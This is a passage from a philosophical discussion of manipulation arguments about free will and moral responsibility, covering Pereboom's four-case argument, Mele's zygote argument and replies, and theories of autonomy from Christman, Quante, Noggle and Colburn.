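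Pereboom also quantifies the manipulation to show that Plum doesn't act on an irresistible impulse. The neuroscientists calculate that they need exactly 15 units of selfishness to guarantee that Plum decides to kill White. The units are expensive, so they produce only 15. If a good journal had just accepted one of Plum's papers, they would have needed 16, and with 15 he would have spared her. Eddy Nahmias worried that readers would imagine the neuroscientists raising the dose if Plum had been kinder. Pereboom answers by supposing that their equipment can't produce more than 15 units.

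Matheson thinks Pereboom has weakened his own argument unnecessarily. The new Plum is easier to blame. De Marco accepted that a person can be responsible after a signal that does no more than a friend's provoking remark, and it is not obvious that a small dose of selfishness does much more to a man who is often selfish anyway. Pereboom expects some readers to waver, and reminds them that the neuroscientists correctly calculated that 15 units would guarantee the murder, and produced them. But in a deterministic world, a smell that tips someone into a decision also guarantees it, given everything else about the situation. The remaining difference is that somebody did the calculation, and Pereboom's undesigned machine was supposed to show that this sort of difference doesn't matter.

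Some compatibilists doubt that even the new Plum acts. Buckareff, whose paper De Marco and Cyr list, argues that direct manipulation undermines intentional agency, not only free agency. On this view, the manipulators' actions become part of the process that leads to the murder, so that process is no longer Plum's own deliberation. If Plum doesn't kill White intentionally, we can't draw conclusions from his case about people who do act intentionally in a deterministic world.

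Anyone who gives this reply must explain why the button destroys intentional agency when bad news and bad smells don't. An explanation that appeals to the neuroscientists' plan won't apply to the machine that came about by chance. The reply also doesn't cover the programmed Plum, whom nobody interferes with as an adult. Pereboom has said that this case alone would show that the compatibilist conditions are insufficient.

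### The zygote argument

Mele's story about Diana, the goddess who designs Ernie's zygote, does without brain surgery. The zygote argument, which Mele presented in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), runs roughly as follows:

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic world, Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't responsible for anything he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no relevant difference between how Ernie's zygote came about and how ordinary zygotes come about in a deterministic world.
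3. So nobody in a deterministic world acts freely or is responsible for anything.

This argument goes from the manipulated person to ordinary people in one step, so small differences can't add up across a series of cases. Demetriou's objection to the first Plum doesn't apply either, because Ernie's thoughts cause one another as anyone's do.

Bypassing views provide no relevant difference here, since Ernie had no judgment to bypass when Diana made him. Mele's 2019 condition doesn't excuse Ernie either, because it applies only to people whose long-standing values were overturned by manipulators. A compatibilist who explains Sally's excuse by bypassing must therefore hold Ernie responsible or excuse him on other grounds, such as Diana's intentions.

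Holding Ernie responsible is not so hard. In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna (2014) observes that, apart from its first moments, Ernie's life is like the lives of people we judge every day. He thinks compatibilists can say outright that Ernie acts freely, without the caution they show about Plum. Fischer takes a hard line on cases where the manipulators act only at the start of a life, which he compares to Leibniz's belief that God determined everything at the creation. He takes a soft line on the Plum case with the button. Mele, who devised the argument about Ernie, has not endorsed its conclusion. According to McKenna, Mele is not inclined to assert that Ernie acts freely, but he isn't convinced that Ernie doesn't.

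Deery and Nahmias object that Diana couldn't perfectly predict what Ernie would do, even in a deterministic world. As De Marco and Cyr point out, this matters only if the argument needs perfect prediction. Suppose there were a small chance that Ernie would fall unconscious just before acting. Diana could no longer be certain that he would act, but anyone who excused Ernie before would probably still excuse him if he did.

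### From ordinary life back to Plum

McKenna advises compatibilists to take a hard line whenever they can. A soft-line reply says that the manipulated person lacks something that free people have. The incompatibilist can then rewrite the story so that the manipulators supply the missing feature, as Pereboom did when he restored Plum's agency. McKenna thinks compatibilists could stop this only by showing that nobody could artificially reproduce the causes of a free action, and he doesn't think anyone can show that.

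McKenna's own hard-line reply to the four cases uses Pereboom's claim that neighbouring cases don't differ in any relevant way, but starts from ordinary determinism. He asks readers to imagine the ordinary Plum in detail, as someone who grew up as other people do and can feel remorse, pride, gratitude and resentment. An open-minded reader should not be certain that this Plum isn't responsible, since that is the question in dispute. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, the reader should be equally uncertain about the trained Plum, the programmed Plum and finally the Plum with the button. McKenna doesn't claim to have shown that any of them is responsible. He needs only to cast doubt on Pereboom's premise that the Plum with the button isn't.

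Pereboom answers that an open-minded reader can be uncertain in two ways. A "confirmed agnostic" thinks that it is unclear whether the ordinary Plum is responsible and that nothing further could settle the question. She would carry her doubt back through the cases, as McKenna says. A "neutral inquirer" doesn't yet believe either answer but is open to considerations that would make one of them rational. Pereboom thinks this is the more reasonable attitude to begin with, and that the button and the programming are considerations of this kind. On his view, they lead the neutral inquirer to a clear verdict about the manipulated Plum, which she should then extend to the ordinary Plum.

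In his 2014 reply, McKenna accepts that readers should begin as neutral inquirers and that the manipulation cases give them some reason to favour incompatibilism. But he thinks details about Plum's humanity and examples from real life are clarifying too. He describes a woman who, as a child, watched a parent slowly die during an early and brutal form of chemotherapy. She came to believe that life should not be squandered, and she regards this experience as a source of her freedom. She didn't choose the experience or control its effect on her, but most people would hold her responsible for acting on the values it gave her. Pereboom grants that her case counts against him, though he adds that we can celebrate what she has made of her life without thinking that she deserves credit for it. McKenna gives more weight to verdicts about converts, new parents and people like her than to verdicts about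 professors manipulated by remote control.

McKenna and Pereboom disagree less by this stage than their labels suggest. McKenna admits that Plum's case is evidence for incompatibilism but denies that it is decisive. Pereboom says that his argument is not "rationally coercive", and that an incompatibilist can't call a compatibilist irrational for having different intuitions about the cases. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any relevant way, the choice between the two views depends on whether one is surer that the Plum with the button deserves no blame or that the woman deserves credit.

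De Marco and Cyr mention another hard-line reply, by Jeppsson, which draws on Strawson's work and concerns the point of view from which we judge Plum. The thought experiment presents him from the outside, as one link in a chain of causes. Science fiction audiences, by contrast, readily praise or blame a robot that follows its program once the story has let them see its choices as the robot does. Knowing about his programming wouldn't help Plum decide whether to kill White, because he would still have to weigh what he stood to gain against her life. According to this reply, since dealing with people normally requires us to see their choices as they do, we should set the manipulation aside when we judge them.

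Pereboom can accept most of this. As Caruso reports, he argues that people can deliberate rationally even if they believe that causes beyond their control determine what they do. It is enough, roughly, that they are uncertain what they will do and believe their deliberation will affect it. So Plum's need to weigh his reasons shows that he can deliberate, but not that he deserves blame.

To judge whether someone is to blame, we also often need facts that the person could not have used in making the decision. Suppose a dinner guest is irritable because someone drugged his wine. He still has to weigh his reasons for and against insulting his neighbour, but we would want to know about the drug before blaming him. A defender of the reply could say that the drug matters because it made politeness harder, and that the guest himself would notice this. But Sally didn't find it hard to refrain from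 killing George; she saw no good reason to refrain. Anyone who judges her only from her own point of view that afternoon will have to blame her as much as they blame Chuck.

### Manipulation without determinism

Another group of critics argue that manipulation cases can't support a conclusion about determinism, whether or not Plum is responsible. Stephen Kearns offers a dilemma, which De Marco and Cyr summarise. If the manipulation removes the victim's responsibility, then the victim differs relevantly from ordinary people, and compatibilists can excuse the victim alone. If something else removes it, then incompatibilists should be able to describe unmanipulated people in a deterministic world who still seem not to be responsible. Kearns describes several unmanipulated people in such a world, and they don't seem to lack responsibility.

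Patrick Todd answers that we may need the manipulation in order to notice that Plum isn't responsible, even though it isn't what makes him not responsible. Matheson calls this move dubious, because someone who believes a claim only because of some evidence should stop believing it when he learns that the evidence has nothing to do with the claim.

Matheson's objection may be too quick, because a manipulation story can reveal something that was already there in ordinary cases. Pereboom follows Spinoza in thinking that people believe they are free because they don't know what causes their desires, and a story about neuroscientists makes the causes hard to overlook. But such a story can also mislead us, so we need some check. Pereboom's undesigned machine provides one by keeping the hidden causes and removing the manipulators. Natalie's storm doesn't provide the same check, because it also replaces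 her whole character overnight, which determinism by itself doesn't do to anyone.

Matt King's dilemma depends on cases that involve manipulation but not determinism. De Marco and Cyr adapt one such case from Mele. Paru is as kind as Sally was, though she dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Manipulators change her values as the psychologists changed Sally's. However, in Paru's world the past and the laws of nature leave some things open. Until the last moment she might choose to kill Peter, choose to kill Pecker or fall unconscious. She chooses to kill Peter, and does.

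If Paru is not responsible, the explanation can't be that the past and the laws determined her choice. This is a problem for libertarians, the incompatibilists who believe that people sometimes act freely, because Paru could have done otherwise in the sense that many of them require, yet she seems to have as good an excuse as Sally. King argues that a libertarian who uses a manipulation argument must say what excuses the victim. If the excuse is peculiar to manipulation, ordinary people in a deterministic world don't share it. If the excuse is that the victim is not the true source of his action, the libertarian needs an account of sources that rules out everyone in a deterministic world but not everyone in an indeterministic one. Compatibilists already reject such an account, so the libertarian can't assume it in an argument against them.

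Pereboom is not a libertarian. He thinks the most plausible kinds of indeterminism wouldn't make people responsible either. If someone's motives for and against a decision are evenly balanced and chance leaves the outcome open, nothing about her settles what she decides. So he can agree that Paru isn't responsible. But her case weakens his claim about what best explains our verdicts. The fact that manipulators replaced their values overnight explains why we excuse both Sally and Paru, whereas determinism can explain only why we excuse Sally.

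The zygote argument is less vulnerable to this objection. De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed indeterministic case in which a designer does all her work before the person is born. They say such cases are hard to construct because the person would have to satisfy the libertarian's conditions and still seem not to be responsible. Without such a case, compatibilists can use Paru to explain why they excuse Sally, but they still have to decide whether Ernie is responsible.

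### Less blame instead of none

Todd thinks that incompatibilists have made their task harder than necessary by insisting that manipulated people are not responsible at all. He proposes a version of the argument with a weaker premise about Ernie:

1. If Ernie is less blameworthy because of what Diana did, then determinism alone also makes people less blameworthy.
2. If determinism alone makes people less blameworthy, compatibilism is false.
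3. Ernie is less blameworthy because of what Diana did.
4. So compatibilism is false.

Many people who would not excuse Ernie completely will accept premise 3, so the argument could persuade readers whom the original zygote argument does not. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reject premise 2. According to compatibilism, people in a deterministic world can be responsible, which is consistent with their being somewhat less blameworthy than they would be otherwise. McKenna is willing to concede that manipulation reduces blame but denies that this decides the matter.

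Premise 1 is also open to doubt. Many people judge Ernie less responsible than Bernie. But Bernie's world is deterministic too, so if Diana's involvement is what lowers our opinion of Ernie's responsibility, determinism alone may not lower it. Todd could reply that both men are less blameworthy than we ordinarily suppose, and that Diana's involvement only makes this easier to see in Ernie's case.

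Other explanations of reduced blame don't apply to everyone. Montminy and Tinney argue that Plum in the first case is less blameworthy because doing the right thing is harder for him. When he has an opportunity to kill for personal gain, he refrains in only a small proportion of the possible situations close to his own. This would not be true of most people in a deterministic world.

Our reluctance to blame the victim may also depend partly on who would be doing the blaming. Todd imagines that God creates a deterministic world knowing that Ernie will kill a man called Jones. It would be absurd for God to blame Ernie, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy. King replies that this doesn't explain why it would be worse for God to blame Ernie than for anyone else to, because if Ernie is blameless, anyone who blames him makes the same mistake.

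King seems right that something else is involved. It would be outrageous for one of Hanna's neuroscientists to scold her for cancelling the recital. A hospice patient's complaint might seem unfair once we knew the whole story, but it would not be outrageous in the same way. Paul Russell suggests that manipulated people can be responsible even though their manipulators have lost the standing to blame them.

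### What would remain one's own

Kane wrote that the citizens of *Walden Two* lack wills of their own because they "are not the original creators of their own ends or purposes". If that is what ownership requires, then nobody in a deterministic world has ends of her own. McKenna doubts that being the ultimate creator of oneself is a coherent idea. He asks why, if we can't have it, we should conclude that nothing less is good enough.

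Pereboom's definition of responsibility, which Caruso quotes, also involves ownership, since a person is responsible for a wrong action only if it is hers in a sense that makes blame deserved. If his argument succeeds, no one in a deterministic world owns any action or value in this way. Greta came to love money over twenty years of choices and Hanna overnight, but causes beyond their control determined both histories. When Hanna learns what the neuroscientists did, she learns which causes produced her greed, but she learns nothing relevant to whether she deserves blame that isn't also true of Greta.

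If Pereboom is right, learning about the implantation doesn't excuse Hanna, because she already had an excuse. A thoroughgoing hard-liner such as Frankfurt would agree that the discovery makes no difference to whether she deserves blame, though he would say that both women can deserve it. The discovery changes what she deserves only if some soft-line reply is correct, or if manipulation reduces blame in a way that determinism doesn't.

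Pereboom's conclusion doesn't rule out other kinds of ownership. Hanna still has the value in Scanlon's broad sense, and may have it in the more demanding sense that it is stable enough to be characteristic of her. Pereboom also accepts a forward-looking kind of responsibility. According to Caruso, he thinks we may ask a wrongdoer why she acted as she did and whether she thinks it was right, in order to protect potential victims, repair relationships and help her improve. None of this requires that she deserve to suffer.

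This kind of responsibility depends mainly on what a person is disposed to do now. As long as Hanna still cares more about money than about keeping promises, it makes sense to ask her to answer for the cancelled recital, however she came to be that way. By the morning after George's murder, Sally is gentle again and has no murderous disposition left to correct. That fits the thought that reproaching her would be cruel, although she may still want to make peace with George's family.

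Autonomy needs separate treatment, because the four cases don't show that governing oneself requires the same control as deserving blame. Someone could accept Pereboom's conclusion and still hold that Greta governs herself in loving money and Hanna doesn't, because Greta's own judgment helped to form the value. An opponent could ask in each of the four cases whether Plum governs himself, and might find it just as hard to say where self-government begins. But people use the idea of autonomy to contrast thinking for oneself with being brainwashed or bullied, and that contrast would still be useful if nobody ever deserved blame.

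The argument also has no bearing on what is good for Hanna. If Pereboom is right, she has no reason to think she deserves to suffer for disappointing the hospice, but she still has to work out whether her life is going better or worse without the cello.

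## Would the person give up the value if she knew where it came from?

When one of the neuroscientists tells Hanna what the team did to her, she learns what happened one night several months ago. She may be furious with the team, but the news doesn't change what money can buy, and it isn't obvious why it should bear on whether money is worth living for.

That depends on what valuing something involves. Sayre-McCord and Smith hold that a person values something when she desires it and believes that it is good. They think this commits her to the idea that her desire would appropriately survive experience, information and reflection. On this view, Hanna's love of money includes a belief that money is good, and learning where a belief came from can remove the reason for holding it. Suppose a tourist thinks it is ten past four because he looked at the station clock, and then a porter tells him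 that the clock stopped last winter. It may be ten past four, but he no longer has any reason to think so. The neuroscientists would have made Hanna believe that wealth is worth a lifetime's devotion whether or not it is. Once she knows this, she can no longer treat the belief's seeming obvious to her as evidence that it is true.

The news doesn't show that the belief is false, and Hanna may have found other support for it since, for example by paying for her sister's operation. The news could even count in the belief's favour if the team had spent years working out what would make her life worthwhile and had chosen money for that reason. She could then object to their interference and still have some reason to think they chose well. In her actual case, the news removes the belief's original support because the cause of the belief had nothing to do with its truth.

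A bare desire contains no belief that could lose its support. A diner who learns that he is thirsty because the cook oversalted the soup is still thirsty, and it makes sense for him to ask for water. If Hanna's love of money were like his thirst, learning where it came from could affect it only through some other attitude, such as a hatred of being used. Someone without such an attitude could learn the origin of her love of money and keep loving it.

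Whether Hanna has reason to give up the value is also a separate question from whether she would. Sayre-McCord and Smith, who count stable attitudes as a person's own, allow that brainwashing can make an attitude stable. But they think stability has no normative weight by itself, and that autonomy also requires a person's values to respond to the reasons she has. So if only the neuroscientists' thorough work keeps Hanna loving money once she learns where the value came from, her love of money is a firm part of her character, but this doesn't make her autonomous in having it.

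### Christman's two accounts

The philosopher John Christman built a theory of autonomy around what the person would do. He proposed the first version in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted it if she had attended to it.
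2. Her lack of resistance did not arise, or would not have arisen, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. The self-reflection involved is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Hanna was asleep, so under the first condition we ask what she would have done if she had been awake and understood the operation. She would have fought it, so she isn't autonomous relative to her love of money.

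The 1991 conditions work less well for people who change their minds about how they developed. A violinist might have fought every lesson her parents made her take as a child, yet love the violin now. Because she resisted the development of this love, the 1991 conditions seem to imply that she can never be autonomous in having it. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman says he came to see the limitations of asking whether a person accepts the process itself. He says he might think his own upbringing was too restrictive and still accept the way he turned out. On this view, autonomy depends on how a person regards the trait in light of its history.

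Weimer recounts a problem Mele raised about the opposite change of mind. After careful reflection, Alice, an addiction specialist, makes herself a heroin addict so that she can experience addiction directly. Later she concludes that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised and that she should get rid of her desire for heroin, but she can't. Since she approved of the whole process, she seems to meet the 1991 conditions. Mele thinks she plainly isn't autonomous in continuing to have the desire.

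In his revised account, Christman deals with both women by asking what the person would think now. His example is a woman who remains devoted to revolutionary activities only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her. She has suppressed the memory. If she would disavow her devotion on realising where it came from, her autonomy is in question, even if she never realises it.

Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes the full statement from Christman's 2009 book. It concerns a person's basic organizing values and commitments. She is autonomous relative to one of them if:

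1. She is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of it, which takes social, bodily, emotional and cognitive abilities.
2. She has the general capacity to reflect critically on it and on the other basic elements that motivate her.
3. We suppose that she engages in sustained critical reflection on it, over a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of the historical processes that gave rise to it.
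4. On that supposition, she would not be alienated from it. To be alienated is to feel and judge that it can't be sustained as part of an acceptable autobiographical narrative, organized by her practical identity over time.
5. No reflection-distorting factors constrain this imagined reflection.

Christman offers these as sufficient conditions for autonomy and says his account of competence is incomplete. The last three conditions make up the non-alienation test. Like the 1991 conditions, the test is about autonomy and does not settle whether to blame the person or whether the value is good for her.

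Christman describes alienation from a trait as more than having doubts about it. An alienated person feels bad about the trait, is moved by it only half-heartedly, feels constricted by it as if by an outside force, and wants to reject it and resist its effects. Christman prefers this idea to Frankfurt's notion of identification, which he finds ambiguous. If identifying with a trait just means admitting that one has it, an unwilling addict identifies with his craving. If it means endorsing the trait wholeheartedly, hardly anyone does, because most of us have mixed feelings about much of what we are like.

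### How much alienation is too much?

Quante replies that the word "alienation" is ambiguous in much the same way. Suppose that Hanna, after hearing the news, is somewhat ashamed of her greed and wishes she cared less about money, but still does business every day without much inner struggle. This mild rejection is one kind of alienation. In some places Christman has a deeper kind in mind, in which the person is so divided that she can't present even a minimally settled sense of herself to others. If only deep alienation matters, Hanna passes the test even though she dislikes the greed that the neuroscientists implanted. If mild alienation is enough to fail, the test is too demanding, which was Christman's objection to the idea of identification.

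The condition is unclear in two other ways. A person may be free of alienation because she has thought about a trait and accepted it, or only because an onlooker supposes that she would accept it if she did. If she doesn't identify with a trait, she may have judged against it or made no judgment at all.

Quante also questions why a negative judgment should count against autonomy. Someone who examines a trait and rejects it is exercising the capacity that autonomy requires. He thinks the trouble arises when she cannot get rid of the trait, or when rejecting it disturbs her so much that she can no longer act. He and Christman disagree less than it seems, since Christman also says that an autonomous person must be able to alter the traits she is deeply alienated from. When Hanna decides that she must give up her love of money, she may be governing herself better than she has for months. It can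 still be true that she was not autonomous in having that love.

Quante would drop the test and presume that people are autonomous until someone gives sufficient reason for doubt. News of a secret operation would presumably count. But he offers no complete list of such reasons, and he doubts that anyone could.

### Sally learns the truth at noon

In Mele's story, Sally wakes up with a killer's values, which psychologists have implanted, and kills George that afternoon. Suppose one of the psychologists had told her at noon what they had done, with proof. Her reaction would depend on how much of her they had changed.

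In the mildest version, the psychologists have given her a desire to kill George and left her kindness alone. The desire has horrified her all morning, and she is relieved to learn from the call where it came from. She wants nothing to do with it, so it fails the non-alienation test, as it should. But she rejects it mostly because she is kind, and she would have rejected it wherever it came from. Suppose the psychologists had instead given her a love of swimming. She might be angry with them and keep swimming. Her love of swimming would then pass the test, although they implanted it in the same way as the desire to kill.

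In Mele's version, the psychologists have erased Sally's kindness and given her Chuck's values. When she puts down the phone, she has to decide whether she still wants to kill George. She cares very little about his life, and killing him appeals to her. Nothing in her new values gives her a reason to disown them because they came from psychologists. She may resent the team for meddling with her, but the revised test concerns what she thinks of the desire, not the method. Like Christman with his restrictive upbringing, she can think they shouldn't have done it and still accept the way she turned out. So she can pass the test, and if she meets the other conditions, she governs herself in wanting to kill George.

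Christman might appeal to the requirement of an acceptable autobiographical narrative. Sally remembers decades of kindness, and a murder fits badly into that story. But the story has to be acceptable to Sally as she is at noon, and she may say that she wasted thirty years being nice to people. Religious converts often describe their earlier lives as years of blindness. If Christman judges the story by Sally's new values, she passes the test, and if he judges such stories by the old values, many converts fail along with her.

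The 1991 conditions give a better result here. If Sally had been awake during the operation and had understood it, she would have resisted with all her strength, at least until the psychologists had changed her so much that she no longer minded. But the same conditions gave the wrong result about the violinist, who did resist. Both are now content with how they were changed, so neither past resistance nor present contentment is enough to tell them apart.

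In the most thorough version, the psychologists expect someone to tell Sally what they did, so they also give her the conviction that people are better off when experts choose their values for them. When the call comes at noon, she is delighted and asks the caller to thank his colleagues. She has no reservations about either the desire or the method.

Christman was aware of this danger in 1991. In a note to *Autonomy and Personal History*, he objects to Robert Young's similar view that a person is autonomous if she still identifies with a desire after learning how she came to have it. He argues that conditioning could be so fierce that the victim would identify with the desire even then. In another note he adds that manipulators could shape a person's entire life coherently, just as they could shape a single set of desires. So he can't rely on the fact that Sally's values agree.

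None of this settles whether Sally is to blame if she goes ahead after the call. Mele's 2019 condition still excuses her, because the call doesn't undo anything the condition depends on. So Sally might be autonomous on Christman's test but not responsible on Mele's condition, the reverse of Fischer's view of such victims.

### Ann and Beth hear different stories

Weimer's doubt about psychological twins targets Christman's test. Ann and Beth have the same present psychology, so they should respond in the same way when each learns her history.

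As stated, this is too quick, because Ann and Beth would hear different stories. Ann would learn that she came to love philosophy through years of study, and Beth would learn that her dean hired brainwashers. Two people with the same tastes can react differently to different dishes. The women share a set of dispositions, one for each story they might hear. If both are disposed to accept a devotion that came from years of study and reject one that came from brainwashing, they will react differently.

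This means that Beth fails the test only if Ann would also reject her own devotion to philosophy on being convinced that brainwashers had given it to her. Ann may well say that philosophy is worth doing however she came to do it, in which case Beth will say the same and both women will pass. If Ann has a horror of mind control, Beth will share it and fail. But the brainwashing is the same in both cases. Under this test, whether the dean deprived Beth of her autonomy depends on an attitude that he copied from Ann along with her work habits, probably without noticing.

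Weimer concludes that only a theory that considers people's histories directly can deal with such cases. Christman's test considers a person's history only through how she would react to learning about it, so she passes if her values make her indifferent to that information, whatever her history was.

Christman could accept that Beth is autonomous if she would keep her devotion after proper reflection. He has a principled reason to, explained in a review of his 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*. He opposes perfectionists, who in his usage think that the validity of some values doesn't depend on the person's own judgment. A perfectionist might say that a soldier can't be autonomous while following a code of honour that demands unconditional obedience, even if he affirms the code after long reflection. Christman's account is meant to include people with such traditional values. In a note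 to his 1991 article, he also says that for any process someone thinks destroys autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way.

That seems right about a person who wanted the process beforehand for her own reasons, but Beth didn't. If she reflected on her devotion and endorsed it, she would be relying on values the brainwashers gave her, whereas the soldier may have had years in which other people and his own experience could challenge the code. If Christman trusts Beth's reflection as much as the soldier's, he agrees with Frankfurt about her, and his attention to history doesn't protect her.

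### Is Sally's reflection distorted?

Christman's fifth condition was supposed to prevent this by requiring that the imagined reflection not result from distorting factors that guarantee a particular outcome. His examples are drugs that prevent settled concentration, torture or intimidation that stops a person from considering alternative ideas, and an upbringing that severely limits her chances to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions.

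On the day of the killing, Sally isn't drugged or frightened. She remembers the arguments against murder and can state them accurately. If something distorts her reflection, it must be her implanted values, which make it practically certain that she will approve of herself. But Ann's values also make it practically certain that she will approve of her devotion to philosophy, and any deeply held values have the same effect. If values that guarantee self-approval count as distorting, Ann's reflection is as distorted as Beth's, and the test excludes people like Ann, whom it was supposed to include.

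Christman could say that Beth's values distort her reflection because brainwashers installed them, while Ann's don't because she formed them herself. This gives the right answer about both women, but it assumes that brainwashing is the wrong sort of history and study the right sort, which the test was supposed to establish. Asking Beth how she would react then adds nothing, because we have already ruled out any reaction based on her implanted values.

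Quante reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He points out that anyone who imagines how a person would reflect must rely on some standard. If the standard is the person's own psychology, the reflection can go wrong wherever her psychology does. If it is a set of general assumptions about what people reasonably want, the imagined reflection has little to do with her or her life. He also notes that when a person fails to be alienated although she should be, Christman can blame a distorting factor, but then the ban on such factors decides the case, not the idea of non-alienation.

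Another way to repair the test is to have the person reflect without relying on the implanted values. This works when the psychologists have added one desire and left Sally's kindness in place. When they have replaced all her values, she still has her memory and intelligence, but no other values by which to judge the new ones. We could instead ask Sally as she was the night before. She would be horrified, but she would be judging a desire that now belongs to someone else, or at least one that the present Sally does not mind having. The repair also fails for Ernie, who never had any values except those that Diana's design led to.

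Ordinary reflection has defects too. Christman uses the title character of Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure* to explain the objection that reflection can misrepresent a person's authentic self. Jude loves his cousin Sue but is still married to Arabella. His Christian upbringing has taught him to feel bound to his wife, and when he reflects, he tells himself that he feels only friendly concern for Sue. His upbringing thus leads him to disown a love that nobody taught him. A person who rejects a trait on reflection may therefore be rejecting something that is more her own than the values she judges it by.

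Reflecting on a commitment can also weaken it even when nothing is wrong with its origin. Christman imagines a woman who tells her partner at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of their relationship. Even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake them both. Similarly, someone who examines how she came to love her husband, and finds that it had a lot to do with loneliness and a cancelled train, may feel less sure of him for a while. The requirement that reflection be sustained over a variety of conditions should exclude such brief reactions, but it doesn't help with Jude, whose scruples last for a good part of the novel.

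Sayre-McCord and Smith's view of autonomy avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on whether the person feels alienated. The call at noon gives Sally a reason to doubt her belief that killing George is worthwhile. If her values don't respond to that reason, she isn't autonomous, however content she feels. Ann gets no such call, so she has no such reason to doubt. But this distinguishes Ann from Beth only once Beth has been told. Before that, neither has reason to suspect anything, and they can differ in autonomy only if the brainwashing itself made Beth's values unresponsive to her reasons. The view also requires an account of what counts as a reason, which Christman's test was designed to leave to the person.

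### Consent that someone has implanted

If approval afterward is unreliable, consent beforehand is a natural alternative. In *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, Noggle (1995) tests this idea with four characters.

An eccentric psychologist kidnaps Jack and conditions him to want to bark like a dog whenever he sees someone wearing a necktie. The urge remains after he escapes. Jill has the same desire because in her culture people in mourning wear ties, and the polite way to greet them is to bark. Noggle calls Jill's desire authentic and Jack's alien. He thinks that a person who acts on an alien desire doesn't act autonomously.

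Hansel finds himself too easily distracted at work and arranges to be conditioned to want to work. Jack's and Hansel's desires both come from conditioning, but most people would call only Hansel's authentic. This suggests that conditioned desires are authentic if the person agreed to the conditioning and alien otherwise.

The case of Gretel shows that this can't be right. A psychologist conditions her to want to return to his laboratory to have more desires implanted. She returns and consents, but her consent doesn't make the new desires authentic, because the psychologist produced it too. The Sally who is delighted by the phone call resembles Gretel, except that she approves after the operation and Gretel approves before the next one. In both cases the manipulators produced the approval that is supposed to show their work is acceptable.

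If consent is what makes a desire authentic, and the consent must itself be authentic, then Gretel's consent would need a further consent behind it, and so on. Noggle concludes that something other than consent must explain the difference, and he proposes an explanation based on how desires form. Often a person wants one thing because she wants another and believes that the first will promote it. Noggle argues that a "quasi-belief" can play the belief's role. A quasi-belief is a state that carries information but is cut off from the rest of what the person thinks. She can't find it by introspection, and evidence doesn't change it.

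Noggle supports this with ordinary examples. After he cut himself opening a box, he found himself pulling his hand back from a knife, though his estimate of the danger had hardly changed. Children learning baseball still flinch from the ball even when they are convinced that raising the glove is safer. He thinks conditioning can work the same way. If Jack received an electric shock whenever he failed to bark at a tie, he now has a quasi-belief that barking at ties prevents pain, though he correctly believes that it doesn't. Noggle considers a desire alien when it comes from a quasi-belief that contradicts one of the person's beliefs.

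A person can be conditioned against their will without acquiring an alien desire, and can acquire one through conditioning they chose. Suppose Hansel is famished every day, and his only food is a cookie that a co-worker gives him when he works hard. He acquires the quasi-belief that hard work satisfies hunger. If he later believes that it doesn't, his desire to work is alien, even though he arranged everything himself. If instead he is well fed and the cookie gives him a feeling of accomplishment, he acquires the quasi-belief that hard work promotes self-esteem. He believes this anyway, so his desire is authentic.

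This account explains why learning where a desire came from may not remove it. Telling Jack about the psychologist can't get rid of his urge, because the quasi-belief behind it doesn't respond to evidence. He may disown the desire completely and still feel it every time he sees a tie. So a person can give up a value in the sense of no longer endorsing it and still be drawn to it.

Noggle also applies his account to what is good for a person. If we gave Jack a drug that removed the distress of not barking, he would seem to gain nothing by barking, whereas Jill would still gain something by greeting a mourner properly. Noggle thinks a theory that equates people's good with getting what they want can explain this, because Jack's desire rests on false information. The same theory should imply that satisfying an alien desire benefits the person if the quasi-belief behind it happens to be true.

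The account doesn't extend easily to Sally or Hanna. It covers desires that come from other desires together with a belief or quasi-belief, but the neuroscientists made Hanna value money as an end. She also openly believes that money is worth pursuing, so she has no belief for a quasi-belief to contradict. If psychologists give their victim matching beliefs along with new desires, those desires are not alien in Noggle's sense.

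### Influence that works only while hidden

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, also looks at what happens to a desire when the person learns its cause. He begins with the fable, made famous in social theory by Jon Elster, of a fox that can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. He asks why this sort of change undermines autonomy when deliberately adjusting one's ambitions to one's circumstances does not. He takes autonomy to be deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. For this, a person must be disposed to endorse her values on reflection, and her reflection must be independent, meaning free from factors that limit how far she is deciding for herself.

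Colburn argues that a person lacks this independence when her commitment is subject to covert influence. An influence is covert if it can explain her commitment only while it is hidden from her. Influences she merely hasn't noticed don't count. Most people never think about what gave them their taste for coffee, but they could find out and go on liking coffee for the same reason. But the fox couldn't go on believing the grapes are sour if it knew it believed this only because it can't reach them.

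Colburn takes his main example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and people leave their seats wanting some. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. Suppose the manager then tells them what he did. Crisp and Colburn agree that the desire may persist, but think its explanation must change. A woman in the queue may say that she was hungry anyway and likes raspberry ripple, in which case she wants the ice cream for her own reasons. Or she may reject the desire, and what she had thought was a harmless wish becomes an unwanted craving.

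This condition doesn't depend on the person's approval in the way Christman's does. Before the manager speaks, the woman in the queue lacks independence whether or not she would mind the trick. So Colburn doesn't have to rely on judgments that the manipulators may have produced, or list bad methods in advance.

Colburn's test is harder to apply to Sally. At noon she learns that she wants to kill George because psychologists gave her Chuck's values. She still wants to kill him, and the psychologists' work still explains why. Colburn could say that the explanation has changed, because she now wants to kill George after considering the facts and judging that it is worth doing. But she made the same judgment that morning, based on the same implanted values, and has since learned only a fact about her past that she doesn't care about. Since the psychologists' influence works just as well when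 she knows about it, it isn't covert in Colburn's sense.

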